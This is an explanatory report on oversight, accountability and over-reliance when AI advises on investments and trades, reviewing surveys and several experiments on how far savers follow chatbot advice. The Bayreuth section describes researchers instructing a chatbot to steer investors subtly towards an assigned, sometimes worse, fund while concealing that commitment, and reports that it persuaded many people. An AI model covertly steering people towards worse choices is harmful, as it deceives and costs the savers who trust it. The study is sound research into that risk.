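# Human oversight, accountability and over-reliance when AI advises on investments and trades

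## How people and AI share financial decisions

Investment advice is a recommendation to a particular person about what to do with their savings. Trading is buying and selling shares, bonds and other assets. AI systems now take part in both by suggesting funds to savers, drafting recommendations for professional advisers and placing orders on exchanges. In most cases, a person still chooses, approves or watches. Human oversight is that person's chance to notice a mistake and stop it. Accountability determines who must answer for mistakes that get through. More mistakes get through when people over-rely on a system, which means following its output when it is wrong or without checking it as carefully as the decision requires.

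An adviser first asks when the client will need the money and how much they could lose without having to change their plans. The answers determine the split between shares, which tend to grow faster but fall further, and safer holdings such as cash and bonds (loans to governments or companies). The adviser then picks products, usually funds that pool many investors' money. A mistake at any of these stages can stay hidden for years, because a badly chosen portfolio still rises in a good market.

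Trading mistakes show up sooner. An order states the asset, the quantity, whether to buy or sell, and often a price limit. A broker passes it to an exchange, whose computers may match it with an opposite order in a fraction of a second, after which the trade is usually final.

People use AI at several points in financial decisions. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about money, mostly from what the user types in. Banks run their own assistants, which can draw on the customer's accounts. A robo-adviser is an automated service that turns a client's answers into a portfolio and usually manages it. Some robo-advisers follow fixed rules and use little that a computer scientist would call AI. Advisers and analysts use AI tools to summarise company reports or compare funds. Trading algorithms decide when and how to place orders. AI agents go furthest, planning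 and carrying out steps such as placing orders without a person approving each one.

Part of the appeal of chatbots is that, for many savers, the realistic alternative is no advice at all. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice and that about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts.

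### From operator to observer

Mills sorts uses of AI by which of five roles they leave to the person. The roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a July 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues. The last column below adds an investing case to each of the review's examples.

| Person's role | What the AI does | Example in the review | A case from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Works on request, as a tool | Summarises product terms | A saver asks a chatbot what a bond fund is |
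| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products while the user refines the search | An analyst and an AI tool value a company in turns |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | An assistant proposes a portfolio and asks how much risk the saver will accept |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions; the person authorises key steps | Prepares an application or transfer | An adviser signs off a trade that software has drawn up |
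| Observer | Acts continuously within preset limits | Executes actions and keeps a log for review | A trader watches an algorithm buy and sell within a loss limit |

The labels describe the human's role, so a "consultant" is a person whom the system consults, roughly the reverse of how a bank would use the word. A customer can also move through several rows while using one product. A robo-adviser's client is a consultant while answering the questionnaire, an approver when signing up and an observer for years afterwards.

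Firms often describe their safeguard as a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve or can change each output before it takes effect. The first three roles fit that description. An approver fits it only for the key steps, and an observer doesn't fit it at all, because the orders have already gone out by the time the observer sees them. Mills expects the risks to shift from accuracy and too little questioning of the AI in the early roles to consent, accountability and redress in the later ones, but doesn't predict that every service will reach the final role. The same software can run with its user as approver or as observer, so the essay behind the scheme calls for autonomy to be a deliberate design choice, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*.

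### What counts as relying too much

When a person checks an AI system's output, there are four possible outcomes, because the output is either right or wrong and the person either accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts all of a very accurate system's advice is just complying, though they will do well. An adviser who approves recommendations without reading them is over-relying on the software even when it is right.

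Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. They point out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A saver can distrust a chatbot's advice and still follow it because the chatbot is free and available late at night.

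Experimenters often record what people would choose before showing them any advice. A saver who already wanted an overpriced fund, for example, might have bought it even if a chatbot had not recommended it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme that counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, gets wrong advice and switches. Older methods count any acceptance of wrong advice, so two studies can report different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour. Raees and Papangelis found that, of 22 experiments, ten used each approach. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so there is little evidence on professionals.

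An investment's outcome doesn't show whether the advice was right, because a sensible portfolio can lose money and a reckless one can double in value. The advice has to be judged by whether it suited the client, given what anyone could have known at the time, and two competent advisers may disagree about that.

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, is one explanation for over-reliance. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it but follow the system anyway. For example, software might recommend putting a client's house deposit into shares when the client's file shows that the purchase is next spring. An adviser who approves without opening the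 file shows the weak form, and one who has read it and approves anyway shows the strong form. Requiring advisers to open the file would help only with the weak form.

People can also rely too little on algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people generally gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. So although experience can make a reviewer better at spotting errors, it can also make them more inclined to overrule a system that is right.

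### Weight on advice

Many financial choices are amounts, and "accept or reject" is too crude for them. The standard measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

Say a saver plans to put 30% of a pension into shares, a chatbot suggests 70%, and the saver settles on 50%. The weight is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5, so the saver moved halfway towards the advice. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the saver adopted it fully. The weight falls outside this range when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it, but this is rare, perhaps under 5% of cases according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025). The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first choice, because the denominator is zero.

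The same paper reports a 2006 review that put the typical weight people give to advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and a 2023 meta-analysis that found an average of 0.39. If two estimates are independent and equally good, it is usually best to average them (a weight of 0.5), so studies normally find that people take too little advice. The claim that savers follow AI too readily runs against that finding.

The average weight people give to advice can hide differences in how they use it. If one saver ignores the chatbot and another copies it exactly, their mean weight is 0.5, the same as for two savers who each go halfway. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies to separate these strategies. Compromise was the most common and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied a lot, and in some studies people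 declined advice more often than they compromised. Savers who copy the advice matter most for oversight, because any error in it carries over in full to their portfolios. A high weight is a fault only when the advice is bad, and the formula doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Mills writes that human oversight "is not a simple safeguard" and can weaken when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or rely too readily on the model. Reviewers can also do harm by overriding output that was fine.

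Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 20 errors and leaves 30. The reviewer also overrides 4% of the 950 sound ones, which adds 38. The total rises from 50 errors to 68, and the firm also has to pay for the review.

This reviewer looks careful, leaving 96% of the sound recommendations alone. But sound recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so overriding even a small share of them introduces more errors than the reviewer removes by catching a decent share of the wrong ones. Only 20 of the 58 overrides, about one in three, are corrections. Review reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the overrides are corrections.

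The break-even point follows directly. The reviewer removes 20 errors, so they can afford to spoil at most 20 of the 950 sound recommendations, which is about 2.1%. More generally, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong, the reviewer catches a share *c* of those and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the rest, then review helps when

*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of a system's errors. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer does more good than harm as long as they wrongly override less than 10% of its correct recommendations. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit drops to 0.4%. A reviewer who was useful can therefore become harmful when the software improves, even if they review the same way as before.

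These numbers are invented, and the result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that every correction produces a right answer, that every mistaken override produces a wrong one, and that the catch rate and the slip rate stay constant over a long day. Most importantly, it assumes that all errors cost the same, which is not true in finance. In the example, the reviewer is still worth having (before wages) if the average wrong recommendation costs more than 1.9 times as much as the average needless override. A reviewer whose job is to stop an order a thousand times too large can therefore be worth having even with many false alarms.

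Which recommendations the firm sends for review also matters. If it could pick out 200 risky recommendations that contain 40 of the 50 errors, and send only those, the same reviewer would catch 16 errors and spoil about six correct recommendations. The total number of errors would fall to roughly 40.

### How many people use AI for money decisions

Estimates from 2026 range from about one in seven adults to four in five young investors. Most of the gap comes from differences in whom pollsters surveyed and what they asked.

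Survey figures on AI use can mislead when they are applied to the wrong group. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports a Gallup poll in which 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it. Only three-quarters of adults had sought any guidance, so the share of all adults is 13% or 14%. InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) gave the 18% as a share of all US adults.

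In the UK, surveys of narrower groups find higher AI use. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), a survey of 5,026 consumers, 16% of those who manage any personal finances used AI to help. Among people who had shopped for investments or pensions in the past year, around a third did. Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a June poll conducted with the Investment Association, found that 54% of 836 investors had at some point used AI for information about investing, including 78% of those aged 18 to 34 and 22% of those over 55. The four-in-five figure comes from the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them.

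Estimates of how many people "use AI to invest" depend on whether the phrase means researching investments with AI or making them because of it. In Verasight's survey of 1,000 US adults, *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), a quarter had used AI for their finances in some way, 11% had researched investment options with it, and 5% had made a specific investment because of it.

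Commercial polls tend to give higher figures. The consultancy EY found that 49% of respondents worldwide had used AI in savings and investment decisions (InvestmentNews, *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions*, 2026). The comparison site BestMoney put use at 58% and trust at 82% (Financial Planning, *82% trust AI for financial information and guidance*). For US adults, the Gallup figure deserves the most weight because Gallup drew its 5,075 respondents from a probability-based panel (The Commercial Record, *Adults Using AI for Financial Help But Few Trust It*, 2026). However, the poll's sponsor, Edward Jones, sells human advice and has an interest in the finding that people trust advisers more.

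There is a gap between the sources of financial guidance people trust and those they use, as the research on reliance would predict. Only 3% of Americans have a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money, while 79% have at least some confidence in financial advisers, Kemp reports. Yet only 32% of those seeking guidance had gone to an adviser. In the UK, 26% of consumers in the FCA survey thought chatbots reliable for financial information or advice, whereas 56% of the young investors said they trust AI tools.

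In the FCA survey, 62% to 80% of people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product said they had compared its advice with other sources, and 14% to 25% said they had followed it, depending on the product. That much checking would be encouraging, but people may overstate how much they do. Mills reports that fewer people would use AI as it gets more control: 36% would use AI that assists, 30% AI that acts with permission and 20% AI that acts fully on its own.

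### Three kinds of accountability

When a recommendation or a trade goes wrong, someone may have to answer to the client, to a regulator or in court.

When AI helps advise a client, a person or firm has to be accountable, because software can't owe a duty or pay compensation. The CFP Board, which certifies financial planners in the US, gives a different reason in its summary of Morga's *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance* (2026). It argues that planners have a fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interests, and that AI can't fulfil this duty because it doesn't completely understand the person's circumstances. That reason looks weak, since a bank's assistant may have access to more of a client's data than any planner does. Chris Brycki, who runs the online investment firm Stockspot, argues in Cyber Daily's *AI financial advice still not trusted, despite use* (2026) that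 someone must be accountable for the advice process and the client's outcome, with a record of inputs, assumptions and checks that would survive a regulator's scrutiny.

In the UK, people who act on a general chatbot's investment advice have no formal route to redress. Only 40% of consumers in an FCA survey knew this. Among those who already used AI for their finances, 41% named a route that doesn't exist.

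Regulators hold the licensed firm accountable, and sometimes individuals within it. They can act over poor controls even if no client has complained. According to the Mills Review, firms remain responsible for their services when the model comes from an outside supplier. *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, by the law firm TLT, singles out the approver and observer roles as those where a regulator may struggle to identify who was in fact responsible. TLT says that having a person "in the loop" won't be enough, and that firms will need to specify what that person should do, what information they get, when they can intervene and how the firm records a challenge.

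Someone who sues over a financial loss usually has to show that the defendant breached a contract or legal duty owed to them and that the breach caused the loss. If a client had the final say, the firm can argue that the client's own decision caused the loss, even if the client could do little to check the AI's advice.

A client may get no money back when a regulator issues a fine, but can win compensation for a mistake that no regulator pursued. A UK saver who loses money on a free chatbot's tip has no adviser to complain to, and no financial regulator supervises the chatbot, so the saver can only go to court.

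## A Korean experiment on how far savers follow AI recommendations

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of an AI recommendation people adopt in their portfolios. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension pot among eleven investment products, saw an AI system's recommended allocation for the same pot, and could then revise their own.

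The participants were 35 to 55 years old and had defined contribution pensions, in which employees choose the investments and bear any losses. For each product they saw past returns, a risk grade and the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns swing. They also stood to earn a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (at most a little over $20), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a computer simulation up to age 60.

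Each person saw one of two recommendations, chosen at random. Two OpenAI models had produced them from the same instructions and product table. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was aggressive and GPT-4o's was conservative.

| | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk products | 20% | 40% |
| Medium-risk products | 20% | 40% |
| High-risk products | 60% | 20% |
| Number of products held | 7 | 10 |
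| Expected return per year | 5.98% | 2.85% |
| Standard deviation | 9.58% | 3.32% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The Sharpe ratio in the last row measures how much extra return a portfolio offers for the risk it carries:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − risk-free return) / standard deviation

The risk-free return is the 0.83% a year on the one product that guaranteed the saver's capital. The aggressive portfolio's ratio is therefore (5.98 − 0.83) / 9.58, or 0.54. This portfolio offers a much higher return than the conservative one, but slightly less excess return for each unit of risk.

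Participants knew that an AI system had made the recommendation, but not which one. Half of each group also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation's logic. The AI's only information about the participants was their age range, so neither portfolio was personal advice. The researchers asked each model 100 times and used the most common reply, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o.

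### How pass-through works

Pass-through is the share of the difference between two recommendations that shows up in people's final choices. To measure it, Choi and colleagues imagined a line running from the conservative portfolio to the aggressive one and worked out where each participant's portfolio fell along it:

position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

*A* is the aggressive portfolio, *C* the conservative one and *p* the participant's, each written as a list of eleven percentages. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results, and |A − C|² is A − C multiplied by itself in this way. The conservative portfolio scores 0 and the aggressive one scores 1.

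The formula is much simpler with only two assets, such as shares and bonds. If the conservative advice is 40% in shares and the aggressive advice is 70%, a saver with 55% in shares is halfway between them and scores 0.5. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. In the experiment, a participant who put everything into the guaranteed product would score −0.44, because that is more cautious than the conservative advice.

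Pass-through is the average final position of people who saw the aggressive advice minus that of people who saw the conservative advice, after adjusting for where they started. It would be 1 if everyone copied the advice and 0 if everyone ignored it. Pass-through was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43).

Comparing two groups isolates the AI's influence better than measuring how much each person changes their mind. Some participants would have altered their portfolios on a second look whatever the AI recommended, and weight on advice, the measure introduced earlier, can count those changes as the AI's influence. Both groups in Korea had a second look, so its general effect cancels out. Participants' changes also followed the recommendation they saw and had no relation to the one they didn't see, which is further evidence that the AI influenced them.

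Suppose one chatbot recommends that savers put 50% of their pensions into shares and another recommends 80%. With a pass-through of 37%, the average share allocations of the two groups would differ by about 11 percentage points. On a £100,000 pension, that is about £11,000 more in shares, and a 40% fall in share prices would add about £4,400 to the loss. The savers may never learn that another chatbot would have advised them differently. The calculation assumes that the Korean figure holds for other people and other pairs of portfolios, which nobody has yet shown.

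### What people changed

Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the advice. On average, they made about half of the recommended change. They also made changes unrelated to the recommendation. Including those who changed nothing, the average weight on advice was 0.41, close to the 0.39 that the 2023 meta-analysis found for advice in general.

The advice clearly affected how much risk people took. People who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with 14 percentage points more in high-risk products than people who saw the conservative one. Their portfolios' expected return was 1.2 percentage points higher, and the standard deviation was 2.1 points higher.

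There was no detectable difference in their Sharpe ratios, but the experiment could easily have missed one. The two recommendations differed by only 0.07 on this measure, and 37% of that is less than 0.03. Choi and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of about 0.06 to 0.08. Even the ranking of the two portfolios depends on the assumption that the products' returns are uncorrelated. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the aggressive portfolio has the higher Sharpe ratio. Since every participant received advice, the experiment also can't show whether AI advice leaves people with better portfolios than no advice.

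The short explanations had no detectable effect either. Pass-through was 0.41 with an explanation and 0.32 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The true effect could still be that large, or even twice as large. The explanatory paragraph described in general terms how the portfolio balanced growth and stability, which gave readers little help in judging whether it suited them. A conversation might do more. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes a chatbot, built by Andrew Lo, Jillian Ross and a colleague, that tries to correct users' mistaken ideas about money as they talk.

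Both models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably recommend different portfolios. The lasting finding is that users changed how much risk they took, settling between their own choice and the recommendation of a system that had almost no information about them. But the money was imaginary, and users saw a single recommendation that they couldn't question. People may behave differently when they are investing their own pensions and can question the chatbot.

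### Whether the advice deserves following

Whether savers are right to follow a recommendation less than halfway depends on how good the recommendation is. Three groups of researchers have recently tested the investment advice of general chatbots. At King's Business School in London, Baeckström and Matkovskyy compared it with the advice of private bankers in *Financial advice behavior* (2025), and the school published the final results in *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's College London, 2026). *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice all their lives. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) examined which facts about a client change a chatbot's recommendations.

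| Study | Clients | AI models | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | Ten fictional wealthy people | Nine, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude | The choices of 190 professional advisers |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Simulated Americans, with questions written by about 1,000 real ones | GPT-5.2, with checks on two others | What people do now, and economic theory |
| Ross and Lo | 1,000 fictional people | GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 | The legal standard that advice must suit the client's full circumstances |

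In the King's study, advisers and models read the same client descriptions and picked one of seven portfolios for each client. Most models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. Under the most cautious AI set-up, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. That gap of almost £42,000 is the worst case, and a 1% annual adviser fee would nearly close it by cutting the human figure to £190,300. Some newer models took more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched them.

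Agreement with these advisers is weak evidence that advice is good, because they answered in late 2019 and early 2020 and tended to project their own taste for risk onto their clients. The claim that caution added little safety also assumes a long investment horizon. In the 2025 draft, moving one step down to a more cautious portfolio among the seven lowered returns by about 1.07 percentage points a year and reduced volatility over ten years by only about 0.35 points. A single bad year is a greater danger to a client who needs the money in three years.

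Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only a third gave an amount in dollars. The researchers then simulated people from age 22 onwards. For each simulated year, they took a question from a real person in a similar position, updated its figures, sent it to GPT-5.2 and had a second model turn the reply into amounts to spend and invest. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job losses and market returns.

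The advice was better than what people do on their own, at least by the standards of life cycle theory, economists' account of how to save and invest over a lifetime. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and shares made up about 30% of the average respondent's savings. The simulated people held about 65% in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced that percentage after about age 45. Almost all of them had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, whereas over a fifth of real respondents in every age group had less.

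GPT-5.2 did worse on the details. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, it advised them to cut their spending by a similar proportion, even though they had savings to cover such a loss. It told almost all retirees to withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year, a familiar rule of thumb that spends savings more slowly than the theory recommends. It also rarely suggested rebalancing, which means selling some of the investments that have grown to restore the intended mix. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra had similar faults.

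Ross and Lo gave the models much fuller information, including each client's age, income, savings, debts, investment timeline and stated risk tolerance. They asked the models to build a portfolio from 20 products, then fitted a statistical model to see which facts predicted the answers. Stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the predictive weight in GPT-4o's decisions about shares and 55% in GPT-5.4's, so the newer model used more of the client's profile. Requiring a web search made the portfolios more diversified, but also made GPT-5.4's recommendations to different clients more alike.

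They object that risk tolerance covers only a client's willingness to take risks, while an adviser must also consider whether the client can afford a loss. A 64-year-old with few savings and a 30-year-old on a high salary should usually get different portfolios, even if both are willing to take risks. The private bankers in the King's draft did use age. Their choices correlated about as strongly with age (−0.41) as with the client's apparent willingness to take risks (0.40). However, Ross and Lo didn't test human advisers, and they combined client characteristics almost at random, so some of their clients would be unusual in real life. They conclude that current models are probably not suitable advisers.

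### Where the studies disagree

The King's researchers found most chatbots too cautious, while Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 would put more of people's money into shares. These results are compatible, because a portfolio can be safer than a private banker's choice and still riskier than what most savers hold. For someone who would otherwise leave everything in cash, the comparison with what most savers hold is more useful.

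A more serious disagreement is over whether the advice fits the person. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the advice changed sensibly with what people wrote. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended that people who mentioned financial hardship save about ten percentage points less of their income. Ross and Lo found that most facts about a client made little difference. Both findings can be right, since advice can change in the right direction but by too little. But Ross and Lo's test is more demanding, and a chatbot that makes poor use of a full profile is unlikely to do better with 43 words.

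The chatbot's advice also depends on how people phrase their questions. In the simulations, prompts from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to $46,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60, mainly because the chatbot recommended fewer shares. Prompts from people who hadn't used AI for financial guidance led to $100,000 (5.7%) less, mainly because the chatbot recommended saving less. A detailed prompt that the researchers wrote improved the advice on spending but didn't fix the lack of rebalancing.

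Women's questions led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less than men's. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", and men words such as "strategy" and "crypto". To separate wording from gender itself, the researchers took questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The combined gap in the recommended share of diversified funds was 1.5 percentage points, with about two-thirds coming from how men and women wrote and one-third from the label. MIT Sloan applies that split to the $60,000, but Choukhmane and colleagues caution that the label test measures one year's advice and doesn't break down the lifetime gap.

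*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) says the label effect could reflect bias in the training data or reasonable assumptions about women's longer lives or greater dislike of risk. Longer lives are a poor justification, since they give shares more time to recover from a fall.

These wealth gaps are averages, and they partly reflect the usual reward for taking more risk. A woman who wants a safer portfolio and gets one has lost nothing, but people who would have accepted more risk are harmed if they never learn that a differently worded question would have led to different advice.

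Recommendations also vary by chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same question five times, the recommended share in equities typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. For any single saver, that variation can easily outweigh the gender effect. Unlike a consistent tilt against one group, though, it partly averages out over years of advice.

### Prudence or attachment

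The Korean savers were arguably being sensible. Those who revised their choices moved almost exactly halfway towards the AI's recommendation, which is about right if its judgement was as good as their own. They also had information that the AI lacked, such as their other savings, their health and how they would feel about a loss. If chatbots give too little weight to a client's capacity for risk, as Ross and Lo found, a saver who knows their own capacity has a reason not to follow the advice fully.

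But many participants misjudged their own portfolios. 27% believed that their first choice had offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, though only 3% of all participants had such a portfolio. People who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios just as much, but less of the change was in the direction the AI suggested. This looks like attachment to their first choice. However, participants were asked about their portfolios after the decision, so some may have formed the belief to justify it.

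A prudent saver would give more weight to advice that was better than their own first attempt, and the evidence that participants did this is mixed. For 59% of participants, the recommendation had a higher Sharpe ratio than their first portfolio, and these people made larger changes. Those of them who revised their portfolios also put more weight on the advice than other revisers did. But across the whole sample, people who received better advice closed no more of the distance to it than the others did. Both motives seem to have played a part, but the data can't show how much each contributed.

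Because people follow advice only partly, it is also hard to decide how much saving to recommend. GPT-5.2 recommended more saving than the economic model could justify with realistic preferences, and Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that high targets could partly make up for people saving less than advised. But a target set for people who follow it only partly would be wrong for those who follow it exactly.

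Savers who compromise with the AI's recommendation lose less from bad advice, even if they don't recognise it as bad, but they also gain less from good advice. Neither portfolio in the Korean experiment was plainly bad, so the experiment can't show whether people would have spotted one that was. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested that directly in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* and found that a chatbot promoting the worse of two funds cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points.

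## A University of Bayreuth experiment on a chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Experimenters usually can't score an investment choice as right or wrong, because a portfolio that is too risky for one saver suits another. Greubel and colleagues, economists at the University of Bayreuth in Germany, avoided this problem by offering people two funds, one of which was a dominated product. A dominated product leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every possible outcome, so anyone who picks it has made a mistake. Such products also exist in real markets. The researchers cite earlier studies in which insurance agents on commission recommended them, and others in which brokers sold the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities.

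### How one fund can always win

Each investor in the experiment received 100 units of play money, worth 25p, in each of six periods. They decided once how much of it to put into an index fund, which copies the movements of a market index, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. In each period the fictional index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. After choosing the amount, investors saw the fees of two providers whose funds both tracked this index, and picked one.

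Both providers charged an order fee on every payment and a management fee, which here was a percentage of the fund's final value. If a saver pays in *x* per period and the order fee is *β*, then *x* − *β* goes into the fund. The market multiplies that money, and the management fee takes a share *α* at the end:

final value = (*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) × *G*

*G* is what one unit invested in every period would have grown to. It is the same for both funds because they track the same index. The fund with the larger (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) therefore pays more whether the index booms or crashes, so the saver's attitude to risk doesn't affect which fund is better.

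Suppose fund A charges an order fee of 1 and a management fee of 3%, while fund B charges 2 and 1%. A is better when

(*x* − 1) × 0.97 > (*x* − 2) × 0.99

which works out as *x* < 50.5. A saver who pays in 100 has 99 × 0.97 = 96.03 units working for them in A and 98 × 0.99 = 97.02 in B, so B comes out about 1% ahead in every market. A saver who pays in 30 does better with A, by 28.13 to 27.72. In general, the fund with the lower order fee wins below this amount:

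threshold = [*β*B(1 − *α*B) − *β*A(1 − *α*A)] / (*α*A − *α*B)

The experiment used larger fees. Fund A charged 2 units and 9%, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%, which puts the threshold at 66.7. Each fund had one lower fee, so investors seemed to face a trade-off, although for each amount, one fund was better.

### Who gave the advice

The researchers compared four main groups and added a smaller one with working financial advisers.

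| Group | Investors | Source of advice | Did investors know of a financial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 300 | None | Not applicable |
| Neutral chatbot | 600 | GPT-5 mini, presented as an AI adviser | No |
| Bank chatbot | 600 | The same model, presented as their bank's | Yes |
| Lay advisers | 600 | Other participants | Yes |
| Professional advisers | 200 | Participants who said they worked as financial advisers | Yes |

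A random draw decided which fund each adviser or chatbot promoted, so the promoted fund was the better one in about half the cases. Human advisers earned £2.50 if their investor chose the promoted fund. In the bank group, that bonus went to another participant, whose only role was to play the bank. Including the people in these roles, 3,700 people took part online in April and May 2026, earning £4.46 on average.

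The researchers gave the chatbot the amount the investor was paying in and the fees of both funds. They told it to keep answers to three short sentences, steer undecided investors subtly towards the assigned fund and never mention that it was committed to one, but they supplied no arguments. When they instead asked the model neutrally which fund was better for 1,000 random amounts, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice in the experiment came from its instructions. The University of St. Gallen's *Be careful financial advice from AI comes with risks* reports that chatbots without such instructions can also suggest portfolios with higher fees than a benchmark.

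### How far investors followed

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Advice moved that share a long way in both directions.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay advisers | 80.1% | 48.8% |
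| Professional advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The 52.8-point gap between the two conditions corresponds to a pass-through of 0.53, compared with 0.37 in the Korean experiment. The two pass-through figures aren't strictly comparable, since the Korean savers could compromise and these investors had to pick one fund.

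Telling investors that the bank had a financial interest made no detectable difference. The bank's chatbot was also more persuasive than the lay advisers, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. The evidence that AI is more persuasive than professionals is much weaker. With only about 100 investors per condition, the professionals' results for the worse fund were statistically indistinguishable from the chatbots'.

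Investors who paid in at least 67 units, for whom fund B was better, chose correctly 87.7% of the time without advice. Those who paid in less chose correctly only 28.1% of the time. *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) concludes that AI can talk financially capable people out of choices they would have got right. The people who invested more did score higher on financial literacy. But most unadvised investors in both groups chose B, so many may simply have looked for the lower percentage fee, which was the better choice only for larger investments.

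When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of larger investors who chose correctly fell below half. Among the smaller investors, a chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices from 28.1% to 74.4%, or to 85.6% with the bank's label. A ban on chatbot advice would take that benefit away from the smaller investors, who needed it most.

### Why the chatbot was more persuasive

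Greubel and colleagues examined 2,000 conversations for an explanation of the chatbot's advantage. Longer exchanges don't explain it, because investors most often sent a single message to human and chatbot advisers alike. The advisers' arguments don't explain it either. GPT-5 mini sorted the arguments into categories, and two human reviewers who checked 5% of the conversations agreed with it 90% of the time. Both kinds of adviser argued mainly from fees, the chatbot in 91% of conversations and humans in 81%. After adjusting for such differences, the chatbot was still ahead by almost 10 points. Measures of vocabulary, tone and readability also didn't account for its lead.

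The researchers then had GPT-5 mini read each transcript and rate the adviser's persuasiveness from 1 to 9. They didn't reveal which advisers were human, and they told the model to ignore the investor's reactions and the quality of the promoted fund. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Each extra rating point went with a 6.6 percentage point higher chance that the investor picked the promoted fund. When the researchers adjusted for the rating, the chatbot's lead in this analysis fell from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, which could be chance. But when they also adjusted for differences in language, a lead of 6.3 percentage points remained.

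This is weak evidence about the cause. GPT-5 mini graded advice it had written itself, and it may rate its own style more highly. Claude Haiku 4.5, from another company, produced similar results, but language models may share biases. Even a perfect rating would show only that the advice was persuasive, without identifying what made it so.

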